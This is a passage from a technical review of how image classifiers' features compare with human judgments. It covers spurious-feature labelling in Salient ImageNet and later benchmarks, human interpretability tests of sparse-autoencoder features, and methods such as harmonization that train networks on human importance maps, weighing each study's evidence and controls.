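People who play ClickMe or have their eyes tracked see only the image, not what happens inside a network. Researchers can also pick a feature inside the network, show people what activates it, and ask whether the feature belongs to the category. Unlike a low human feature alignment score, this method can identify what a network responds to instead of the object, such as the water around a duck.

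### Labelling units as core or spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, distinguish core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature of band aids. They looked for both kinds among the 2,048 units in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They chose this kind of network because its units often respond to patterns that people can recognise.

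Labelling every unit for every category would take far too long, so they selected five units per category. The network's score for a category is a weighted sum of the units' activity, which makes each unit's average contribution easy to compute:

$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activity of unit $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to category $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the unit's weight for that category. The five units with the largest contributions went to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, five workers saw:

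- the five images that activated the unit most, out of those the network assigned to the category
- heatmaps showing where in these images the unit was active
- altered copies of the images that exaggerated whatever activated the unit
- the category's name, definition and Wikipedia links, with three sample photographs

The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

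The workers decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. A unit counted as spurious for the category if at least three of the five workers chose a separate object or the background.

The first version covered 232 categories, chosen from those that several networks found easiest or hardest. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000:

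| | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 232 | 1,000 |
| Labelled pairs of category and unit | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Categories with at least one spurious unit | 93 | 357 |
| Categories with five spurious units | 3 | 15 |

About one label in eight is "spurious", but this share depends on how many units are selected. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so a longer list would probably contain a larger share of spurious units.

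Some labels also rest on a narrow majority. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows the workers' answers for one unit that contributes to the category Alpine ibex. Three thought it focused on the mountain or the background, and two thought it focused on the animal, one of whom mentioned its leg and head. The unit was labelled spurious in the dataset.

The labels record whether a feature is part of the object, not whether people use it to recognise the object. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame can hide the matchstick beneath it and still be good evidence that a matchstick is there. A network that relies on the flame may be doing what a person would.

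### Adding noise to the labelled regions

To turn the labels into a benchmark, Singla and Feizi used the units' heatmaps as masks. They took the 65 images in each category that activated a unit most, and added random noise wherever the unit was active:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $m$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, usually 0.25. The researchers preferred noise to black patches because a network might fail on black patches simply because they are unfamiliar.

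A standard ResNet50 correctly classified 95.4% of the drake images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. Across categories, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as on core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two.

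That conclusion did not hold up in the extended version. Singla and colleagues noted that the two kinds of noise had gone onto different sets of images, and that the core and spurious masks could overlap. They switched to a single set of images, enlarged the core masks, and treated everything outside them as spurious. They also introduced a score that allows for how well a network copes with noise in general:

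$$\text{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise on it, and $\bar a$ their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If a network is right 70% of the time with noise outside the core and 50% with noise on it, the average is 0.6, the largest possible gap is 0.8, and the score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

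Among the 42 networks, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Both averages are positive, so the networks typically depended more on the object than on its surroundings. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet average from 0.44 to 0.38. The lowest scores came from transformers that were trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, and had no further training on ImageNet.

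### Sorting real photographs instead

Wang and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the extended version, later abandoned the noise test. Noisy images are unnatural, and the results depended on the strength of the noise. Comparisons between designs were also unfair, because developers train some networks, especially recent transformers, on noisy images.

Their replacement uses unaltered photographs. They standardise the activity of each of the category's spurious units to the same mean and spread, then average across those units for each image. They then compare a network's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest averages to its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. For otters, this roughly means comparing otters in water with otters on land.

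All 89 networks were 10 to 30 points less accurate on images without the spurious features. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP networks did unusually well on these images and adversarially trained networks did unusually badly. (The paper's introduction reverses these two findings, but its results and appendix agree with each other.) In the noise test, CLIP transformers had appeared to rely most on spurious features. The two benchmarks use the same labels but give opposite results for CLIP, so the method of testing can matter as much as the labels.

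The photographs are more realistic than the noise, but those with and without the spurious feature also differ in other ways. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger where the core features are smaller. An otter in water may therefore also appear smaller, which would make it harder to recognise and hide some of the water's benefit.

In 15.7% of the categories, the spurious feature lowered accuracy instead of raising it. On average, networks were 54.2 points less accurate on car wheels when the body of the car was prominent, presumably because they answered with a type of car. Most of the spurious features (63.8%) are core features of another category. In the five categories where the effect was most extreme, 80% of the images with the strongest spurious features showed several labelled objects, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Many of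 the answers counted as errors are therefore reasonable, because the photograph shows several objects but has only one accepted label.

Wang and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of five networks, using 100 images per category in which the spurious features were weak or absent. This reduced the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The rest of each network stayed the same, so its internal representations must already have contained enough information to recognise an otter on land. Lonnqvist and colleagues found a similar result with broken outlines.

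### Features that trigger the answer on their own

A spurious feature does more damage if the network names the object when only the feature is there. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for such cases, and they labelled combinations of units instead of single ones. For each category, they multiplied the activity of every unit by its weight and ran a principal component analysis over the category's training images. The contributions of the components, $\alpha_l$, add up to the category score:

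$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

The components capture how images within a category differ, so they can pick out a minority that have something in common. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution. The ten components whose images the network assigned most confidently to the category went to a human labeller, a machine learning researcher. The labeller marked a component as spurious if three things were true:

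- the generated image mainly showed something other than the object
- the five training images with the largest contributions all showed the same thing
- the heatmaps mostly missed the object

The work took about 13 hours for all 1,000 categories. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious and kept 322 of them, in 233 categories.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs that show the spurious feature without the object, 75 for each of 100 categories. For hummingbirds, the score is the probability that a network rates "hummingbird" as more likely for a photograph of a real hummingbird than for one showing only a feeder or red flowers, so a perfect score is 1.

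| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with separate categories for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which should make a network less likely to treat them as signs of a hummingbird or a koala. Networks first trained on it still made some of these mistakes.

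These results are evidence against the idea that networks became accurate by relying more on shortcuts, which Fel and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues suggested as a reason for falling alignment scores. The more accurate networks here mostly rely on these features less. But the ResNet50 in the first row would probably have scored better on photographs chosen without it. It was one of four networks used to choose the photographs, and a photograph entered the test only if at least two of the four misclassified it.

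Researchers can also use the components to check directly whether the labels describe something the network uses. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the ResNet50's category scores, the network's result rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Their search also showed that Salient ImageNet had missed the feeders for hummingbirds, the graffiti for freight cars and the plants for koalas, even though the network behind it relied on all three. The five units selected for hummingbirds mostly responded to similar images, and none responded specifically to the feeder. A category without a spurious label may therefore still have spurious features.

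Nearly two-thirds of ImageNet categories have no spurious label in Salient ImageNet. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by taking candidate cues from GPT-4 instead of from a network's units. GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with an object, and an object detector sorts photographs by how clearly they show each one. On everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised the object 88.0% of the time with the most influential cue present and 67.6% without it. Picking the most influential cue from a long list exaggerates the gap somewhat, though Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than in a random baseline. The method works on models whose units nobody has labelled, but it depends on GPT-4 suggesting the right cue.

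### Predicting where a feature will activate

All these labels depend on people being able to work out what a feature responds to from a few examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests whether people can do this for six vision transformers.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder rather than single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. This encourages each feature to stand for a single pattern.

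Earlier tests showed people examples that activated a unit strongly or weakly, and asked which of two new images activated it more. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that people can often answer by elimination. When uninformative images replaced the strongly activating examples, people should have been right half the time, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. An earlier study had ranked the ResNet50 higher, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead.

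The new test uses the three features that contribute most to the network's answer for each of 559 images. For each feature, people see an artificial image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that also activate it, and heatmaps for the photographs. They then click where they expect the feature to be active in another photograph. In a second task, people describe the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

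A click's score depends on the rank $p$ of the activity at that point among all the pixels in the new photograph's heatmap, from 0 to 1. If $p_\mu$ is the rank of the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the average value has rank $p_\mu = 0.7$, a click on a pixel with rank 0.94 scores 0.9. The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75-p_\mu/2$, which is 0.4 in this example.

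The table gives the median click scores as percentages, with how closely people's descriptions of the same feature agreed and how confident they were in them:

| Network | Learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
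| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood ViT-B's features best, even though the four newer networks were trained on larger datasets and are more accurate. They were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a labeller's confidence is a poor guide to whether a label is right.

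Whether a click counts as correct depends on a heatmap made by an attribution method, so the scores may change with the method. With a second attribution method, ViT-B still scores highest at 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) are close behind and ahead of ViT-S (69.2). ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is more secure than its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

### What goes with features that people understand

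*Capability ≠ Interpretability* then compares the click scores with other properties of the six networks:

| Property of the network | Correlation with click score |
|---|---|
| Features active in small, confined areas | 0.91 |
| Agreement with people on broad similarities (two datasets) | 0.84 and 0.71 |
| Agreement with people on fine similarities (two datasets) | 0.20 and −0.41 |
| Overlap with the image regions people use | 0.14 |
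| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 |

Judging broad similarity means deciding, for example, whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while judging fine similarity might involve comparing two species of butterfly. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report the same contrast. They also wrote *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, with a fourth researcher, and used the same kind of test in both papers, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

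With only six networks, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. Only the correlation for confined features reaches that threshold, and the 0.84 for broad similarities falls just short. The result for confined features may also be partly a product of the method, since the same heatmaps determine both how confined a feature is and whether a click is correct.

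The correlation of 0.14 across these six networks shows no sign of the link one might expect between human feature alignment, which means using the same regions as people, and having features that people understand. A link can't be ruled out either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.76 to 0.85.

The features depend on the autoencoder. A second autoencoder with a different random start recovered 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. Leaving out the features that did not reappear changed no network's click score by more than 3.3 points, so the comparison between networks is fairly stable. The autoencoders also missed between 10% and 29% of the variation in the networks' activity, and nobody judged that part.

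Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, ran a smaller human test of whether features from two sources correspond. People saw the images that most activated one feature and chose which of two other sets of images belonged to its counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times higher for features that an automatic measure rated as well matched than for features from autoencoders trained without any matching. If people were right 50% of the time on the features trained without matching, they would be right 73% of the time on the well-matched ones. People can answer by elimination when choosing between two sets, but that should matter less here because both conditions used the same task.

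### The drawing style changes the answer

Most of these studies show people heatmaps, and the way a map is drawn can affect how well it seems to fit. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet50. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that either showed or hid each part of the image. In each of 60 trials, they saw one map drawn with nine different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and selected every version that captured the outlined object well.

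Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose maps that fitted imperfectly. They measured fit as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. When the fit was poor, the drawing style made little difference. As the fit improved, people accepted more drawings, especially in the detailed styles. For every 0.1 increase, they accepted about 0.85 more of the nine contour drawings and 0.80 more of the heatmaps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. Viewers can disregard a heatmap's faint regions, whereas a mask shows everything above the cut-off as equally important.

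People also forgave maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little, accepting 3.59 of the nine versions on average compared with 2.41. For maps that covered too much, the drawing style mattered a good deal:

| Drawing style | Versions accepted out of nine |
|---|---|
| Contour lines | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 3.90 |
| Mask | 2.63 |

Most participants were not AI specialists, and all the maps came from one attribution method, so the exact numbers may not apply in other settings. But the workers who labelled Salient ImageNet also relied on heatmaps. If they were as forgiving as these participants, they labelled some units as core when the heatmap covered both the animal and its surroundings, and the true number of spurious units is higher than 630.

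## Training networks to match human maps

Researchers can raise a network's human feature alignment by training it on human importance maps. This training also helps test whether the score is meaningful. A network might learn to produce human-like maps but otherwise work as it did before, in which case a high score would mean little. If the network also becomes more human-like on measures the training did not target, the score probably reflects a broader similarity to humans.

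A network trained to match ClickMe maps through its gradients will probably also match similar maps of new photographs. Testing how well the network performs on partly hidden images, or how well its internal activity predicts brain recordings, is more informative because neither test involves an attribution map.

### An attention module trained on ClickMe

Linsley and colleagues first trained networks on ClickMe maps in 2018, in the paper that introduced the game. They added an attention module to six layers of a ResNet50. The module multiplies a layer's activity by weights that depend on the image. It computes one weight for each kind of feature and one for each location, and learns how to combine them. The training loss was

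$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|_2}-\frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|_2}\right\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ penalises wrong categories, $R^l$ is the ClickMe map shrunk to the size of layer $l$, and $A^l$ is the strength of the module's weights at each location. Dividing each map by its length means only its pattern counts. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the maps matter, and a value of 6 improved both accuracy and agreement with people.

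| Network | Human maps in training | Top-1 error | Agreement with ClickMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 63.7% | 44% |
| ResNet50 | ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31% |
| ResNet50 with module | None | 53.9% | 64% |
| ResNet50 with module | Bounding boxes | 58.1% | 76% |
| ResNet50 with module | ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% |

The last column is the correlation with the human maps divided by 0.58, the agreement between two players, although the paper describes it as a fraction of the "variability" in those maps. The rise from 64% to 89% means that the correlation rose from about 0.37 to 0.51. The loss acts directly on the module's weights, and the researchers compared these same weights with the human maps. The higher agreement therefore mainly shows that the module learned its training task and could do it on new photographs.

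To find out whether the drop in error depended on the details of the maps, Linsley and colleagues replaced each map with a bounding box, a rectangle around everything the players had marked. Training with the boxes raised the network's agreement with people but made it less accurate than training with no maps, so the details did matter.

In another control, they trained an ordinary ResNet50, without the module, to match its activity to the maps. Its error fell slightly, but its agreement with people dropped to 31%, the same as the agreement between two players' maps of different photographs. In both controls, accuracy and agreement with people moved in opposite directions.

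All the errors are high because these networks learned only from photographs with ClickMe maps. On the full ImageNet training set, where about 16% of the images have maps, training with the maps lowered the module's error from 27.3% to 26.2%. Bounding boxes made almost no difference. Human maps may help most when training images are few.

The module also worked on photographs from another collection, COCO. Linsley and colleagues compared its strongest weights with the outlines of animals and vehicles in 2,055 of these photographs. The overlap, as a share of the total area the two covered, was 0.26 with ClickMe training and 0.03 without. Even a perfectly human-like module would score well below 1, because people mark parts such as a face or a wheel rather than the whole object.

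### The harmonization loss

Harmonization does not require a special module. Fel and colleagues designed it for any network whose attribution map can itself be differentiated. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big(z(P_i(g(f_\theta,x)))\big)^+-\big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+\Big\|_2+\mathcal{L}_{CCE}(f_\theta,x,y)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

It has the following parts:

- **The two maps.** $g(f_\theta,x)$ is the attribution map of the network $f_\theta$ for the image $x$, in this case the gradient, and $\phi$ is the ClickMe map.
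- **The pyramid.** $P_i$ produces level $i$ of a stack of $N$ maps. The first level is the full map, and each further level is a blurred, smaller copy of the one before. ClickMe maps are not precise to the pixel, so the coarse levels let the network match a region without matching every pixel in it.
- **Standardisation.** $z$ subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall size of the gradient does not matter.
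- **The positive part.** The superscript $+$ sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the places of above-average importance.
- **The classification loss.** $\mathcal{L}_{CCE}$ is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right category $y$ a low probability.
- **The weight penalty.** The last term discourages large values among the network's weights $\theta_j$, a common way to limit overfitting.

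Suppose a photograph has four patches, with values of 0, 0, 1 and 7 in the human map and 10, 10, 20 and 80 in the gradient map. Standardisation turns both into −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and 1.71, and keeping only the positive part leaves 0, 0, 0 and 1.71. The maps match, so the first term is zero.

The loss ignores the order of the less important places, whereas human feature alignment ranks every place in the image. Training therefore does not optimise the score directly, although the loss and the score are closely related.

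### How much the score rose

Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks on ImageNet. For photographs without a ClickMe map, they used only the classification loss and the weight penalty. The vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 also scored much higher, but its accuracy hardly changed.

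Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from Fel and colleagues' training recipe rather than from the human maps. They compared harmonized networks with versions that other developers had trained. For VGG16 and ResNet50, they checked that their recipe reproduced the published accuracy without the human maps, but they do not mention such a check for the transformer.

In 2023, Linsley and colleagues published results for six harmonized networks:

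| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Human feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ViT-B16 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| ResNet50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 78.6% | 45.3% |

All six scores are above the 38% scored by the best ordinary network in the 2022 survey. But the three most accurate networks have the three lowest scores, so there may still be a trade-off between accuracy and score after harmonization. None of the six comes close to the 85.8% accuracy of the most accurate network in that survey. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize very large networks such as CLIP, and suggest that doing so might take more human maps.

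Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, also varied the weight given to human maps during training. Raising this weight tenfold increased MaxViT Tiny's score from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. The same change had no clear effect on ConvNext Tiny's score, which stayed between 71% and 75%.

### Clicktionary and partly hidden images

Harmonized networks also scored better against Clicktionary's maps, which they were not trained on. Fel and colleagues show this in a plot without stating the scores. Clicktionary used different photographs and a human partner, so the networks did not just memorise ClickMe's maps. The comparison still uses gradients, which harmonization trains directly.

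The experiment with partly hidden images is a better test because it scores only the networks' answers. Harmonized networks again did better than the trade-off among ordinary networks would predict, and the vision transformer stood out most. Its accuracy rose with the share of visible features much as people's did, although the loss did not require this.

The correlations between the three human measures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Fel and colleagues calculated them with and without the harmonized networks:

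| Scores compared | Without harmonized networks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe and Clicktionary | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ClickMe and masking | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Clicktionary and masking | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The correlations rise because the harmonized networks score high on all three measures, but a few extreme networks have a large influence. These are probably ordinary correlations, which depend on how extreme the values are. Adding four networks to the original 84 could raise a rank correlation from 0.21 to only about 0.31, even if all four came top on both measures.

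### Neurons in monkeys

Harmonization trains a network's gradients, but it may also change the network's internal representations. The 2023 study of monkeys' visual cortex by Linsley and colleagues used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Two monkeys each saw a different set of 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared at many positions relative to the monkey's gaze, which produced a map of how strongly each part drove the neurons.

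For each network, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the neurons' responses from a layer's activity and tested it on a photograph they had left out. The network's score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses for its best layer, divided by a noise ceiling.

The six harmonized networks predicted the monkeys' neural responses better than the best of 135 ordinary networks. The difference was significant in both recorded areas of the first monkey (average t = 5.30 and 6.11) and in the one recorded area of the second (6.89). Linsley and colleagues say that harmonized networks explain 50% to 60% of the variance in neural activity, but their score is a normalised correlation, not a share of variance.

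Cleaner gradients alone cannot explain this result, since the predictions use the networks' internal activity. However, the choice of neurons may have favoured the harmonized networks. The electrodes were in parts of the cortex that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players almost always mark an animal's face. Training on ClickMe could therefore make a network's features more face-centred and so better at predicting these neurons. To make its predictions, a harmonized ResNet50 relied mostly on parts of faces, arms and heads, while an ordinary one relied more on backgrounds and edges.

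Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of face-selective neurons could bias their results. They point out that these neurons also respond to other objects, and that ordinary networks show the same trade-off on three public datasets from neurons that respond to objects. This evidence supports the trade-off, but the gains from harmonization were on the face-selective neurons. Testing the harmonized networks on the public datasets would show whether the gains extend to other neurons.

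### Adversarial attacks

*Adversarial Alignment* tested whether harmonization changes how a network responds to attacks. For each of 1,000 photographs, a program repeatedly followed the network's gradient to find a small change to the image that would alter the network's answer. Linsley and colleagues recorded the size of the change and its rank correlation with the ClickMe map.

Attacks on harmonized networks matched the ClickMe maps significantly better than attacks on any of the 283 ordinary networks. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted only the face. But this measure is barely independent of the training, because the attack follows the gradient, and harmonization trains the gradient to match ClickMe maps.

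The size of the attack is a more independent measure. Fooling a harmonized ResNet50 took an average change of 14.69, measured as the distance between the original and altered images. Linsley and colleagues report this as an improvement over ordinary training. Fooling a ResNet50 with adversarial training took a larger change, 23.95, but that network was 14% less accurate on ImageNet. Harmonization therefore gave the network some robustness without training it on attacks.

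As with the 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues, a smoother gradient might explain both the robustness and the more human-like maps, even if the network kept using the same parts of the image.

### Attention rollout did not change

The vision transformer's attention weights provide a second map, the attention rollout. The rollouts of the harmonized and ordinary transformers matched ClickMe about equally well (0.38 and 0.393). If harmonization had redirected the network to the parts that people mark, we might expect the harmonized transformer's rollout to match better.

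Fel and colleagues call this surprising. They conclude that harmonization changes how the transformer turns visual information into a decision, but not where it directs its attention. This is possible because rollout tracks how the layers move information and leaves out anything else they do to it.

Another explanation is that harmonization mainly changed the gradients. Training can change a network's gradients with little effect on its outputs, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the transformer now relies on different parts of the image.

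The masking experiment supports Fel and colleagues' interpretation, because the harmonized transformer's answers became more like people's. But the ordinary transformer may have had a different training recipe, which could also affect how it responds to images with hidden parts. Comparing two transformers trained with the same recipe, one with human maps and one without, would remove this doubt. Scoring both with a method that does not use gradients would show whether harmonization changed which parts matter.

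### Training on the wrong regions

A network trained on human maps may improve for reasons other than the maps' content, because any extra term in the loss can change what a network learns. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this possibility on networks that answer questions about photographs.

HINT and SCR are two methods for training networks to match human maps. HINT penalises a network when its gradients rank the regions of a photograph differently than people do. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong answer even more. Both methods raised accuracy on a dataset where the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a network fails if it gives the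 most common training answer without using the photograph.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with reversed human importance, so that the network had to rely on irrelevant regions, and with random importance:

| Regions the network had to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
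| Random, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without either method, accuracy was 40.1%. The irrelevant and random regions helped about as much as the human ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They argue that the extra loss makes it harder for the network to fit the training data, so it relies less on which answers are common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They also tried a loss that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero and uses no information about regions. Applied to only 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% accuracy. On a dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR with human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

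Training on the human regions did have some effect on the gradients. The trained networks more often gave a correct answer that depended most on a relevant region, but this was true of only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate the value of human guidance. These networks receive a list of detected objects instead of the image itself, and the detector often misses or misnames what the question is about. In their data, only 30% of training questions came with all the necessary information, and guidance based on location alone pointed to the wrong objects more than half the time.

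They filled in the missing objects during training and tested the networks on questions where the necessary objects were present. The most successful method, VisFIS, raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% on questions with unfamiliar answer patterns. Without the filled-in objects, accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 57.6%. Less precise guidance, based on location alone, gave 66.4% with the missing objects filled in, which suggests that pointing to the right objects matters. HINT raised accuracy much less, from 62.5% to 64.2%.

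Harmonized networks receive the whole photograph, so missing objects are not a problem for them. Harmonizing a network with maps from the wrong photographs would still be a useful control. Like most ClickMe maps, these maps are bright in the middle, and that alone might make a network less sensitive to the edges of a picture. Controls without any human maps, such as those Fel and colleagues trained, cannot rule this out.

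### A transformer tuned on mouse maps

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) included this control. Knights tuned the attention weights of a vision transformer on the mouse maps in the Salicon collection, which stand in for eye movements. One version was trained on each photograph's own map, and another on maps from other photographs.

One part of the loss pulled the network's attention rollout towards the human map, and the other kept its final summary of the image close to the original network's. Knights updated only the attention weights, about a third of the network.

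The version with the right maps agreed better with people than both the original and the control on all five measures of agreement. Knights also tested two known human preferences, for living things over objects and for small objects over large ones. The table shows the difference in attention density for each:

| | Living minus non-living | Small minus large |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.077 | 0.030 |
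| Original network | 0.021 | −0.007 |
| Tuned on the wrong maps | 0.025 | −0.0004 |
| Tuned on the right maps | 0.029 | 0.009 |

The wrong maps produced half of the shift towards living things and about two-fifths of the shift towards small objects. Without this control, researchers would have attributed both shifts entirely to the content of the maps.

Knights argues that the reversed preference for small objects reflects a real change in the network's representations, because the loss had no term for object size. But the human maps already favour small objects, so a network that learned to copy the maps would show the same reversal.

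Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unusual photographs. Knights takes this as evidence that human-like attention has no downside, but accuracy held partly because the loss discouraged any change to the summary from which the network derives its answer. The result also shows that a map can be only weakly related to a network's answers. This training made the rollout more human-like without changing accuracy, whereas harmonization changed the gradients but barely changed the rollout's agreement with people.

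The same approach failed on a ResNet50, where Knights used Grad-CAM maps and updated only the last block of layers. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The failure probably has more to do with the procedure than with the architecture, since agreement dropped even on the measure that the training was meant to improve, and Fel and colleagues improved both the score and the accuracy of a ResNet50 by harmonizing it. Knights suggests instead that transformers are uniquely suited to this kind of training because their attention weights are separate from the rest of the network.

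Human gaze may be more useful when the task is uncertain. Knights cites Koorathota and colleagues (2023), who trained a vision transformer on drivers' gaze and found that this improved its predictions of whether to steer left or right, especially under high uncertainty.

### Better maps without better generalisation

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found evidence in chest X-rays against its own starting assumption. The assumption was that if a network fails on new data because it relies on the wrong parts of an image, correcting its maps should help.

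Two datasets were built, each with a misleading cue. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and most of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, networks had to detect pneumonia, and most of the sick patients in the training set had been X-rayed from the same side. The test sets reversed these patterns, so a network that relied on the cue would do badly.

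The researchers marked the relevant region of each image, using a circle that left out the edges for the heart task and expert boxes around the disease for pneumonia. They then compared ordinary training with five methods that use these regions:

- **Masked** scrambles everything outside the region during training.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal activity for the scrambled image and for the full one.
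- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell these two kinds of activity apart, and the first network to prevent it.
- **GradMask** and **RRR** penalise gradients outside the region, which makes them the closest to harmonization.

In the table, AUC is the probability that the network rates a sick patient as more likely to be ill than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how well the gradient map fits the marked region.

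| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
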